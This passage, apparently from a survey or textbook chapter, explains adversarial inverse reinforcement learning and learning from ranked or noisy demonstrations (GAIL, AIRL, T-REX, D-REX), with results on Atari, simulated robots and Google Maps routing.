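### A classifier in place of the inner loop

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned whether a learner that only has to imitate needs this loop. They proved that if IRL can choose any reward function, planning with the result gives a policy whose occupancy measure equals the demonstrator's. In a large environment, a few recordings miss most states, so an exact match would be useless because the learner could never enter those states. Ho and Ermon therefore match the occupancy measure approximately.

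Their method, GAIL, trains two networks. One is the learner's policy. The other is a *discriminator*, $D(s,a)$, which estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator and not from the learner. (Ho and Ermon's own formulas use $D$ for the opposite probability.) Training adjusts the discriminator to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))],$$

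and the learner receives the reward $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$. The best possible discriminator is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\eta_E(s,a)}{\eta_E(s,a) + \eta^\pi(s,a)}.$$

If the demonstrator visits a pair three times as often as the learner, $D$ is 0.75 and the reward is 1.39; at a third as often, $D$ is 0.25 and the reward is 0.29. The learner therefore shifts towards pairs it visits less often than the demonstrator does. Each round makes one small change to the discriminator and one to the policy, so it doesn't require solving a complete reinforcement-learning problem.

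On the simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the demonstrator's performance with every amount of demonstration data that Ho and Ermon tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of that performance. The demonstrator was a program trained on the true reward, and GAIL needed about as much simulator interaction as that program had.

GAIL doesn't produce a usable reward function. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that once the learner matches the demonstrator, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action. The reward is then the same everywhere, so any behaviour is optimal.

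### Getting a reward back from the classifier

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial IRL, gives the discriminator a particular form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the learner's own probability of taking the action, which is known, so training only has to adjust $f$. The learner's reward is

$$\log D(s,a) - \log(1 - D(s,a)) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

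which is $f$ plus the entropy bonus from the maximum causal entropy model.

Suppose the demonstrator turns left at an intersection 80% of the time, the learner turns left 50% of the time, and both reach the intersection equally often. The best $f$ for turning left is $\log 0.8 \approx -0.22$. The learner receives $\log 0.8 - \log 0.5 \approx 0.47$ for turning left and $\log 0.2 - \log 0.5 \approx -0.92$ for turning right. Once the learner also turns left 80% of the time, $D$ is 0.5 for both turns, but $f$ is still higher for the left turn.

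However, this $f$ is just $\log \pi$, the reward of the driver who has no destination and likes her usual turns. To get something more useful, Fu and colleagues split it into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The terms in $h$ are potential shaping, so $h$ can absorb the shaping and leave the reward in $g$. Fu and colleagues prove that at the optimum $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the outcomes of actions are deterministic, and the environment meets a technical condition on how its states connect. The proof also assumes that the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model exactly, so it doesn't cover demonstrators who make the systematic mistakes described earlier.

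### A reward that changes during training

Alternating small updates avoids the inner loop, but the reward then changes while the policy is learning from it. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate the value of a state from past rewards, which here came from earlier versions of the discriminator. Tucker and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling the rewards after each discriminator update to keep their mean and spread fixed, although which actions earn the most can still change.

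Even the sign of the reward can affect what the learner does. In many simulations, an episode ends when the robot falls over. GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive, so a learner that stays upright longer collects more reward, whether or not it moves like the demonstrator. A reward of $\log D$ is always negative, so it favours falling over early.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to compare such choices. The positive reward did much better than the alternatives in the five of their ten tasks where longer episodes went with better behaviour. Its advantage disappeared when they removed the incentive to prolong or shorten episodes, so much of what looked like successful imitation had come from the sign of the reward.

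### Recognising the demonstrator by irrelevant details

A discriminator can use any difference between the demonstrations and the learner's recordings to tell them apart. If all the demonstrations come from sunny mornings and the learner practises under a grey sky, the colour of the sky is enough. The learner then gets a low reward however well it drives.

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) showed that this happens even when nobody introduces such a difference on purpose. People gave 100 demonstrations of lifting a red block with a remotely controlled simulated robot arm, and the learner had to do the same from camera images. A version of GAIL that ended practice episodes early once the learner seemed to be succeeding scored about 165 out of 200. Its score fell to about 30 when the researchers added two blocks irrelevant to the task.

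The discriminator had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. Any other arrangement identified the learner, whatever the arm did next. Żołna and colleagues confirmed this in two ways:

- They collected 25 more human demonstrations and showed them to the discriminator, which classified them as the learner's.
- They started the learner's practice episodes from the arrangements in the original demonstrations, so that the positions gave nothing away. The learner then did much better.

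This problem gets worse as the learner improves. At first, its clumsy movements distinguish it from the demonstrator. Once it moves well, only irrelevant details distinguish the two, and the reward stops being informative.

General methods for preventing memorisation don't solve this, because the discriminator has to detect the red block's position to reward lifting it. Żołna and colleagues took the first ten frames of every episode, when neither the person nor the learner has done anything useful yet, and penalised the discriminator for telling the person's frames from the learner's. The learner then scored about 180 in the version with extra blocks when the researchers also randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured the images, and about 10 when they didn't.

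The remedy relies on the researchers' knowledge that early frames contain no evidence about the task. That assumption would be wrong if the demonstrator cared how the blocks were arranged at the start, and the demonstrations alone can't show whether she did.

### Atari games in 2018

At the time of Tucker and colleagues' study, programs with access to the score beat people at 70% of Atari games, but no IRL method had reached human level at any of them. The researchers adapted adversarial IRL to images and gave it eight recorded games. On the racing game *Enduro*, this baseline scored zero, the same as random play.

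The baseline had trained its discriminator on only the learner's latest 1,024 steps, so Tucker and colleagues added samples from many earlier rounds. They also trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses each frame into a short list of numbers and can redraw the frame from that list. Standard autoencoders tended to lose small objects, such as the ball in *Pong*. Their version assigned each pixel to one of a few classes of object, each with its own shade, and drew the ball much more sharply.

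To measure overfitting, they tested the discriminator on new games by the same demonstrator. A discriminator that hadn't overfitted would misclassify these as the learner's about half the time, and a higher rate meant it had memorised the original eight games. More data sharply reduced this rate. On *Enduro*, the compressed images reduced it further, but the extra data did more to improve the learner's play. This suggests that overfitting was only part of the problem.

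With the extra data, the learner nearly matched the demonstrator at *Catcher*, a simple game of catching falling blocks. In *Enduro*, it scored some points by accelerating and staying on the road, but it never learned to avoid other cars, and its score remained far below the demonstrator's, which was over 400.

Human error can't explain these results, because the demonstrator was a program trained on the true score that played close to optimally. Large inputs, few demonstrations and unstable training were enough to cause the failure. The study only tested early methods, and methods that learn from ranked demonstrations, covered in the next section, have since outscored their demonstrators in several Atari games.

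### People and programs demonstrate differently

Most of these experiments used programs as demonstrators. Orsini and colleagues also compared programs with people on two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand. People sometimes paused to think, so the most common action in a state could be to do nothing. Under a Boltzmann model, this would look like a preference for staying still. People also decided when they had finished, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the learner may have been unable to match people's occupancy measure exactly.

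With demonstrations from people rather than a program, discriminators worked better when they were smaller and more strongly restricted, which suggests that people's quirks are easier to overfit than a program's. They also worked better when given only the states, without the demonstrator's actions.

The best reward formula also changed, from adversarial IRL's with demonstrations from programs to GAIL's with demonstrations from people. Orsini and colleagues suspect the reason is that adversarial IRL's formula in principle penalises a learner infinitely for entering a state the demonstrator never visits, while GAIL's penalty is always finite. They concluded that programs are a poor substitute for people in such tests. Two tasks are little evidence for a general rule about which formula to use, but they do show that a method's ranking on artificial demonstrations may not hold for human ones.

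*SynthDemo-RL* (2026) also finds a large difference between human and artificial demonstrations, for robots that act from camera images and written instructions. It compares policies trained by supervised learning on human demonstrations with policies trained on the same number of artificial ones. All the artificial demonstrations were successful, and the starting positions came from the same source, but the policies succeeded 97.7% of the time with human data and 56.7% with artificial data. The artificial movements often hit the limits on how fast the arm could move or rotate, and this stopped when the researchers imposed limits measured from people. The study did not try to infer a reward, but a discriminator could easily use such differences in movement too.

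Another response to scarce data is to generate more of it. *SD2AIL* (2025) uses a diffusion model to produce synthetic demonstrations and adds them to the real ones used in adversarial imitation. This may make training more stable, but the synthetic demonstrations add no new evidence about what the demonstrator wanted.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an answer for rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ known features. Suppose the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model with entropy weight $\alpha$, and actions have certain outcomes. With a large number $n$ of demonstrated trajectories, the expected squared error in the weights is approximately

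$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert_H^2 \approx \frac{\alpha d}{n}.$$

The subscript $H$ means that errors count more when they affect behaviour more. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

The number of pixels doesn't appear in this formula, so if 22 features capture everything that matters, a camera image requires no more demonstrations than a road map. If each of the 28,224 numbers in an Atari state were a separate feature, the same accuracy would take about 1,300 times as many demonstrations. The theorem doesn't cover a deep network that has to find its own features, but the comparison suggests that much of the difficulty with images is finding the features. As in smaller problems, more data doesn't correct a wrong behavioural model.

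Finding every reward that fits the behaviour is harder still. Lazzati and colleagues (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that no method can learn the feasible reward set efficiently when there are very many states, even if known features determine the rewards and transition probabilities linearly. They therefore ask how compatible a given reward $R$ is with the demonstrations, measured by how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible return under it:

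$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_E).$$

The feasible set contains exactly the rewards for which this gap is zero. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm takes a proposed reward, estimates its gap, and uses the estimate to classify the reward as compatible or not. They prove that it does so efficiently in these linear environments, but it does not generate the rewards to test.

### Cheaper planning

Reward inference can work at a very large scale when planning takes little compute and the features are known. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) fitted rewards to 110 million trips on a road network with 200 million states. They divided the world into regions and merged road segments where drivers had no choice. They also simplified planning by having the model consider all possible routes for only the next few turns, then assume that the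 driver takes the best route for the rest of the trip. The model predicted most accurately when it looked ten turns ahead, and it trained 70% faster than when it considered all routes for the whole trip.

Training the worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years, spread over many machines. Its top-ranked route exactly matched the driver's on 49.6% of trips, compared with 42.8% for travel times with hand-tuned penalties, a relative gain of about 16%. In a smaller test on mopeds and scooters, the relative gain was 24%. The choice of IRL algorithm mattered much less, since the next-best one was only slightly less accurate.

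Road maps avoid most of the difficulties of images. The program has data on which road the driver is on and where each turn leads, and a standard search algorithm can find the best route. But a reward with 360 million parameters can still fit errors that have nothing to do with preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model fitted their trips by assigning a large positive reward to the gated stretch. That reward improves the routes, but it doesn't show that drivers prefer that stretch. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model learns some rewards that don't reflect what drivers want, even after they filtered out poor-quality trips.

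*Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) applies a similar idea to robots and images. At each point in a task, the method tries many short sequences of actions in a simulator and gives more weight to those with high reward under the current estimate. It then compares where these sequences lead with the next few steps of the demonstrations and adjusts the estimate. On a simulated hopping robot, looking 5 steps ahead gave a score of about 1,100, and looking 20 steps ahead gave over 3,000, close to the demonstrator's 3,222. Looking 100 steps ahead was barely better than 20 and took more than ten times as much practice.

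Xu and colleagues also tested the method on a car-racing game with 96-by-96 images. It earned 40% of the demonstrator's return, compared with 9% for the best competing method and nothing for GAIL or adversarial IRL. The car kept to its lane and took sharp turns, but drove too slowly. The other methods' low scores may partly reflect their settings. Adversarial IRL also scored only 1% on the hopping robot, where Orsini and colleagues found that well-tuned adversarial methods do very well. Xu and colleagues did tune every method, but adversarial training is sensitive to many details.

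Xu and colleagues' method needs a simulator that can restart from any state. The demonstrator was again a program, this time with random noise added to its controls in some tests. They note that real human errors may be more structured than this noise.

### Rewards from pretrained models

By 2026, researchers no longer had to learn all the features of an image reward from a few demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows the features to come from a pretrained network, and *SynthDemo-RL* uses Robometer-4B, a pretrained model that estimates a robot's progress on a written instruction from video. The section on world models describes a 2026 result on real robots.

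A pretrained model can make it much easier to recognise a task in an image, but its score may also depend on how the robot moves. In two sets of tasks, Robometer-4B's progress estimates rose less steadily during the artificial demonstrations than during the human ones, although both reached similar levels by the end. The scores alone don't show whether the artificial movements made less steady progress or the model was biased towards movements that looked human. They also measure progress towards a goal that somebody has already written down, whereas IRL would have to infer the goal.

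## Can a learner do better than the people it learns from?

A learner can outperform its teacher if it works out what she was trying to do and then does it with fewer mistakes. Researchers disagree about how far standard IRL can achieve this. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that existing methods can't significantly outperform the demonstrator, because these methods look for a reward function that makes her behaviour appear near-optimal. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) accept in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that Bayesian and maximum-entropy IRL can recover the right reward from slightly suboptimal demonstrations, but they say these methods generally can't produce a policy much better than the demonstrator's.

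Whether a learner can do better than its demonstrator depends on the kind of mistakes the demonstrator makes and on how the learner uses the reward. A learner that uses feature matching only matches the demonstrator's average performance. The Boltzmann model can discount random mistakes, so if a driver takes the better of two turns on 70% of mornings, a planner that maximises the inferred reward takes it every morning. But if she takes the worse turn on 70% of mornings, the same planner takes that turn every morning and does worse than she does.

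Huo, Wang and Xu, in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, show one way that a demonstrator's mistakes could be random enough to average out. Their demonstrator misjudges the value of each action by a random amount and picks the action that looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, her choices follow the Boltzmann formula, and larger errors correspond to a lower $\beta$. The derivation assumes a new, independent error for each action every time she chooses. This assumption fails for a driver who misjudges the same turn in the same way every morning, so her error never averages out.

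### Learning from a ranking

Brown and colleagues instead ask which attempts were better. Suppose a new driver makes the same trip three times, spends 15, 9 and 5 minutes stuck in traffic, and ranks the trips from worst to best in that order. If we assume all three trips were near-optimal, we have to conclude that she hardly minds traffic. If we fit a reward to her ranking, it can penalise traffic, and a planner can then look for a route with none. The planner can do better than her best trip because the reward captures the direction in which the trips improved, though it might capture the wrong direction if something else changed along with the traffic. The ranking also rules out a constant reward, which fits any set of unranked demonstrations.

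Their method, trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), trains a neural network $r_\theta(s)$ to give higher total reward to better recordings. For two recordings $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, it treats the probability that a judge prefers $\tau_j$ as

$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} r_\theta(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_i} r_\theta(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} r_\theta(s)}.$$

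This is the Boltzmann formula again, applied to a judge choosing between recordings. Training minimises $-\log P$, summed over pairs in which $\tau_j$ ranks higher. If the network gives the better recording a total of 3 and the worse one a total of 1, $P$ is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the totals are swapped, the loss is 2.13, so training pushes them towards the right order.

T-REX doesn't need the demonstrator's actions or a model of the environment. Once it has learned the reward, it trains the policy in a single reinforcement-learning run, which avoids the computationally intensive loop of planning and updating the reward.

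Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs, which isn't much for a network that has to learn from images. T-REX cuts out random snippets, 50 to 100 observations long in most Atari games, and labels each pair by which whole game was better. Some of these labels are wrong, because a weak game can contain a good stretch. Brown and colleagues also never let the snippet from the better game start earlier than the one from the worse game. Otherwise, the network might have to rate the opening of a good game above a late stage of a bad one. This rule encourages rewards that rise as the player makes progress.

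The researchers used 6,000 pairs of snippets for most games. In *Enduro*, a racing game, a learner trained on snippets scored nothing, so they used 2,000 pairs of whole games with most of the frames removed. In every game, they also hid the score and the number of lives so that the network couldn't use them.

### Results with ranked demonstrations

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded a program playing 12 times, at successive stages of its training, and ranked the recordings by their true scores. They then repeated the experiment with rankings by people. Paid online workers watched pairs of recordings and chose the better performance. The researchers took the majority of six answers for each pair, leaving out ties and pairs that most workers were unsure about. The table shows the scores.

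| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of human ranking | T-REX, human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

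With true rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. GAIL beat the average demonstration in only one game, although it received recordings from the best stage of training. The T-REX figures are averages for the best of three training runs, so a typical run would score lower.

In some games, the inferred reward was accurate for play that was better than anything in the demonstrations. In recordings of *Space Invaders*, the screen with the highest predicted reward had no aliens left, which no demonstrator had achieved. The method failed completely on *Hero*, where the player has to get through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and fighting enemies.

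In a test with a simulated two-legged runner, the worst set of demonstrations showed the robot crawling, and the best of these covered a distance of 12.5. The T-REX policy trained on them crawled in a similar style but covered 46.9. A program trained on the true reward reached 199. The learned reward was good enough to improve the crawl, but the policy didn't learn to run.

### How good does the ranking have to be?

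Brown and colleagues report that the human rankings were between 63% and 88% accurate, although their detailed results give 58.6% for *Enduro*. With these rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Accuracy alone doesn't explain where it succeeded. In *Beam Rider*, a ranking that was 63% accurate worked slightly better than the true one, while in *Enduro* a slightly less accurate ranking reduced the score from 587 to almost nothing. The researchers expect demonstrators to rank their own attempts more accurately than the workers who made these rankings, since some workers may have clicked at random to finish the job.

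They also tested ranking errors on a simulated hopping robot by swapping neighbouring recordings in the true ranking. T-REX performed well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. However, these swaps mostly misorder attempts of similar quality, and a person who misunderstands the task could make much worse errors.

If the demonstrator is practising, her later attempts are probably better, so T-REX can use the order in which she made them instead of having someone rank them. For the crawling robot, this worked about as well as the true ranking, with a distance of 51.4. The demonstrator there was a program in training, and a person may improve less steadily or learn a bad habit.

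The researchers also tested T-REX on games played by human novices, again using 12 recordings per game, ranked by score. T-REX beat the best human score in three of the five games, with 6,869 against 875 in *Q\*bert*, 1,092 against 470 in *Space Invaders*, and 20,000 against 4,210 in *Video Pinball*. It did worse in *Montezuma's Revenge*, scoring 0 against 2,600, and in *Ms Pacman*, scoring 551 against 1,360. Like *Hero*, these two games involve mazes and several competing objectives.

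None of these experiments combined human play with human rankings. A researcher who didn't already know what the players wanted would need both, because without a known score he would have to ask someone which attempts were better.

### A high score with a poor reward

The largest improvement in the table, in *Q\*bert*, is weak evidence that T-REX inferred the right reward. When Brown and colleagues compared the learned reward with the true score on games better than the demonstrations, the two agreed poorly. The learner had found a trick that none of the demonstrations showed. It could earn points repeatedly by luring Coily, an enemy that chases the player, off the edge of the playing area.

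A learner can therefore outperform its demonstrator for reasons that have little to do with the demonstrator's goals. This matters less if the aim is a high score, but most applications of IRL have no score to check, and the learned reward is the only evidence that the learner has improved.

### Making a ranking out of noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for anyone to rank the attempts. Their method, disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX), has four steps:

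1. Fit a policy to the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Let the cloned policy act, but replace a share $\varepsilon$ of its actions with random ones. In Atari games, they used shares of 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with 20 recordings of each.
3. Rank the recordings by noise, with the least noisy first.
4. Run T-REX on this ranking.

The idea is that something is probably good if it becomes rarer as the noise increases, probably bad if it becomes more common, and probably unimportant if its frequency stays the same.

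D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, which were two simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. All the demonstrations came from partly trained programs. The next table compares D-REX's Atari scores with those of a learner that received a reward of 1 for every step it survived.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
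| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

The survival reward uses no information about the demonstrator, yet it beat her best score in three of the seven games. Brown and colleagues ran this comparison because D-REX scales its predicted rewards to between 0 and 1, so every extra step adds reward. As with GAIL's positive rewards, this alone could explain some of the apparent success. D-REX did better than the survival reward in every game except *Pong*. The clearest evidence that it learned more than survival comes from *Enduro* and *Seaquest*, where a player can survive indefinitely by doing nothing and the survival reward was useless.

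### When is an improvement guaranteed?

Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1, and let $e(s)$ be its error in state $s$. Write $\pi^*$ for the best policy under the true reward, $\hat\pi$ for the learner's policy, $\Phi$ for a policy's discounted feature totals and $J(D)$ for the average return of the demonstrations. The learner does better than the demonstrations, on average, if

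$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) \;>\; \lVert \Phi_{\pi^*} - \Phi_{\hat\pi} \rVert_\infty + \frac{2 \max_s |e(s)|}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. The first term on the right is the largest difference between the learner's feature totals and those of the best policy, and the second allows for errors in the reward. So a better demonstrator requires a more accurate reward.

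With a discount factor of 0.99, the second term is 2 if the error is at most 0.01 in every state. An error of 0.5 in a single state raises it to 100, even if neither policy goes near that state. Checking the condition requires knowing the true reward, so it shows what an improvement depends on but can't be used to confirm that a particular learner has improved on its demonstrator. Huo and colleagues prove a similar condition without assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Like the first condition, theirs requires a demonstrator with enough room for improvement and a sufficiently accurate learned reward, and it becomes much harder to satisfy as the planning horizon grows.

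Rankings can help because they reduce the error in the reward. An optimal demonstrator's choices don't show how bad the options she rejects are, but a ranking at least shows which of them is worse. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison requires that

$$w \cdot (\Phi_{\text{better}} - \Phi_{\text{worse}}) > 0.$$

Kim and colleagues point out that comparisons can add linear constraints like this one to the feasible reward set. Brown and colleagues' analysis of D-REX shows that, under simplifying assumptions, each random constraint removes about half of the remaining wrong weights, so seven constraints would remove 99% of all the wrong weights.

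Real comparisons provide less information than that. Ranking 12 recordings gives 66 pairs, but if the reward is a weighted sum, the 11 comparisons between recordings next to each other in the ranking imply the other 55. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample random constraints on the true reward in practice, and they propose using noise instead.

### When more noise doesn't mean worse behaviour

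D-REX relies on behaviour getting worse as noise increases. Suppose there are $n$ possible actions and the cloned policy picks the best one with probability $q$. With a share $\varepsilon$ of random actions, the probability becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,q + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}.$$

Adding noise lowers the clone's chance of choosing the best of $n$ actions only if its chance without noise, $q$, is greater than $1/n$, which is the chance of picking that action at random. If the clone copies a driver who takes the worse of two turns 70% of the time, $q$ is 0.3. Noise raises the chance of a correct turn towards 0.5, so the noisiest trips are the best on average, and D-REX ranks the trips in the wrong order because it assumes that less noise means a better trip.

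Brown and colleagues prove that adding noise gives the right order with high probability, but they assume that $q$ is the same in every state. People are more often good at most of a task and consistently bad at some part of it. A driver might be sensible everywhere except that she never takes a certain shortcut. Random actions make the rest of her trip worse and occasionally send her down the shortcut. The shortcut then appears mainly in trips that are ranked low, so the learned reward may penalize it. Anything she does consistently becomes rarer as noise increases, whether it is a skill or a bad habit. D-REX is therefore better suited to removing random slips than to correcting systematic mistakes. Difficulty with systematic mistakes is also the main limitation of the Boltzmann model.

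In the researchers' tests with partly trained programs, the average score fell almost steadily as the noise increased. However, a cloned policy with no randomness could get stuck, for example by never launching a new ball in *Breakout*, so they set the lowest noise level for Atari at 2%. The learner also sometimes sat at the start screen and collected a stream of small rewards. To prevent this, they added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last. They acknowledge that this builds in some knowledge of the task, and that doing nothing might be the best choice in very risky situations.

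### Using the amount of noise

Chen and colleagues object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. They prove that, with three levels, D-REX's loss function places the return of the middle recording exactly halfway between the other two. If those two had 0% and 100% noise, the middle recording would get the same return whether it had 1% noise or 50%.

They measured how noise affects performance by adding it to trained policies in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. Performance followed an S-shaped curve whose position and steepness varied between tasks. Their method, self-supervised reward regression, first runs adversarial IRL on the demonstrations to get a rough reward and a policy. It then adds noise to the policy, fits an S-shaped curve to the estimated returns, and trains a new reward function whose total for each trajectory matches the curve. They also added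 noise during the adversarial training to make the rough reward more reliable for poor behaviour.

On the hopping robot, the new reward had a correlation of 0.94 with the true one, compared with about zero for D-REX. D-REX's loss function reached 0.88 when trained on the same recordings as the new method, so most of the gain came from better recordings. The curve mattered much more on a four-legged robot, where the correlation was 0.97 with the curve and 0.20 with D-REX's loss function on the same recordings.

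The new rewards also led to better policies. The hopping robot's return was 3,298, compared with 1,574 for D-REX and 1,253 for the best demonstration. For both methods, however, the researchers trained each policy on whichever of five learned rewards agreed best with the true reward, which nobody would know in a real application.

In *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) also use the size of the difference in noise between two recordings. They assume that the difference in return is proportional to it, which is hard to reconcile with an S-shaped curve. But they use this assumption only to guide the network to represent recordings with similar noise levels in similar ways. On the two-legged runner, their method earned 4,956, compared with 1,991 for Chen and colleagues' method and 1,724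 for D-REX. It also beat D-REX in all six Atari games they tried, although its *Q\*bert* score of 125,903 came from a known loophole.

Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Cui and colleagues, which found that Chen and colleagues' method beat its demonstrators mainly because it assumed that noise worsens performance, and that the exact shape of the curve relating the two mattered less. If so, the later methods depend on the same assumption as D-REX and could fail with the same kinds of demonstrators.

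Chen and colleagues tested their method on a real table tennis task. They demonstrated five weak topspin strokes by guiding a robot arm by hand. The robot's successful strokes returned the ball 32% faster on average than the demonstrations. It succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for adversarial IRL.

### People with poor skills or poor controls

T-REX has done much worse with human demonstrations in at least one later test. For *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) collected 100 games of *Lunar Lander* played by non-experts with a video game controller. The players averaged a return of 173. T-REX got −569, and behavioural cloning, GAIL and adversarial IRL also got negative returns.

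Their own method doesn't learn a single reward. It starts from the idea that people often settle for behaviour that is good enough, and it tries to produce behaviour that the demonstrator would accept whatever her exact priorities. The researcher lists features that should be small, such as the distance from the landing pad and the speed of rotation. For each feature $f_k$, the learner pays a penalty of

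$$\max\big(0,\; \alpha_k\,(f_k^{\text{learner}} - f_k^{\text{demo}}) + 1\big),$$

which is zero only if the learner beats the demonstration by a margin of at least $1/\alpha_k$. If the penalty is zero for every feature, the learner's landing is at least as good under any weighting of the features that penalises them all.

This removes the need to extrapolate a reward, but it requires the researcher to know which features matter and in which direction. Syed and Schapire had already proved that a learner with such knowledge can be guaranteed to do better than its demonstrator. On the human *Lunar Lander* data, one version of the new method scored 193, slightly above the players' average but well below their best score of 303. This is encouraging, but the other four versions scored between −487 and 6.

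A learner can improve the score and still do something the demonstrator might reject. In the same study, T-REX learned to balance a pole on a moving cart almost perfectly, scoring 199 compared with 116 for the demonstrations, but it moved the cart from side to side much more than the demonstrators had. If they cared about keeping the cart still, the result was worse despite the higher score.

Sometimes a person knows what to do but has poor controls. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) consider people who operate a robot arm with a joystick that controls only some of the arm's axes at a time. Their demonstrations reach the goal, but slowly and in separate segments. An imitator copies these segments, even though the robot could move along all its axes at once.

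The method therefore ignores the person's actions and learns how close each state is to the goal. A state $k$ steps before the end of a demonstration gets the value $\delta^k$, where $\delta$ is slightly less than 1. The robot's reward for each step is the increase in this value. Earlier methods of this kind gave states outside the demonstrations a value near zero, which discouraged the robot from trying shortcuts.

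Li and colleagues instead look for stretches of the robot's own practice that begin and end in states whose values the network predicts confidently, and they fill in the values of the states in between. Suppose the robot takes only nine steps to get from a state 100 steps from the goal to one 10 steps from the goal, passing through states no person visited. After three of those steps, the method treats the robot as 70 steps from the goal, so the robot gets a steady reward along the shortcut.

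In a pick-and-place task on a real robot arm, the learned policy finished in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for behavioural cloning. The method depends on the researchers' assumption that people were slow only because of the joystick. If someone had moved slowly to avoid knocking over a glass, the recordings might look much the same, and nothing in this training would make the robot careful.

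## Can several imperfect demonstrators make up for the lack of an optimal one?

Several imperfect demonstrators can sometimes reveal more about a reward function than any one of them, because a wrong reward that fits one person's mistakes may not fit another's. This only helps if their mistakes differ. The strongest results also require knowing roughly how much reward each person loses through mistakes.

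### A weaker demonstrator beside an optimal one

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) consider a researcher who watches one optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones. They give the example of a racing team with professionals, test drivers and trainees. For each weaker demonstrator $i$, the researcher knows $\xi_i$, the most by which this demonstrator's return can fall short of the optimal demonstrator's.

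Suppose one demonstrator always walks past a side room to reach something worth 3. If she is optimal, the room is worth at most 3, but it could be worth as little as −1,000,000 or less. A second demonstrator always enters the room, and the researcher knows that she falls at most 0.5 short of optimal. Ignoring discounting, the room must then be worth at least 2.5. If the second demonstrator enters only one time in ten, her average loss is a tenth of what it would be if she always entered, so the room could be worth as little as −2.

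In general, suppose the optimal demonstrator never takes action $a$ in state $s$, but weaker demonstrator $i$ sometimes does. The amount $\zeta(s,a)$ by which that action is worse than the best one then satisfies

$$\zeta(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_i}{d_i(s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s)},$$

where $d_i(s)$ is how often, with discounting, she visits the state, and $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ is how often she takes the action there. A weaker demonstrator therefore adds nothing if she behaves exactly like the optimal one. She also adds nothing if $\xi_i$ is so large that any behaviour would satisfy it. The most informative person does something quite different from the optimal demonstrator and does it almost as well.

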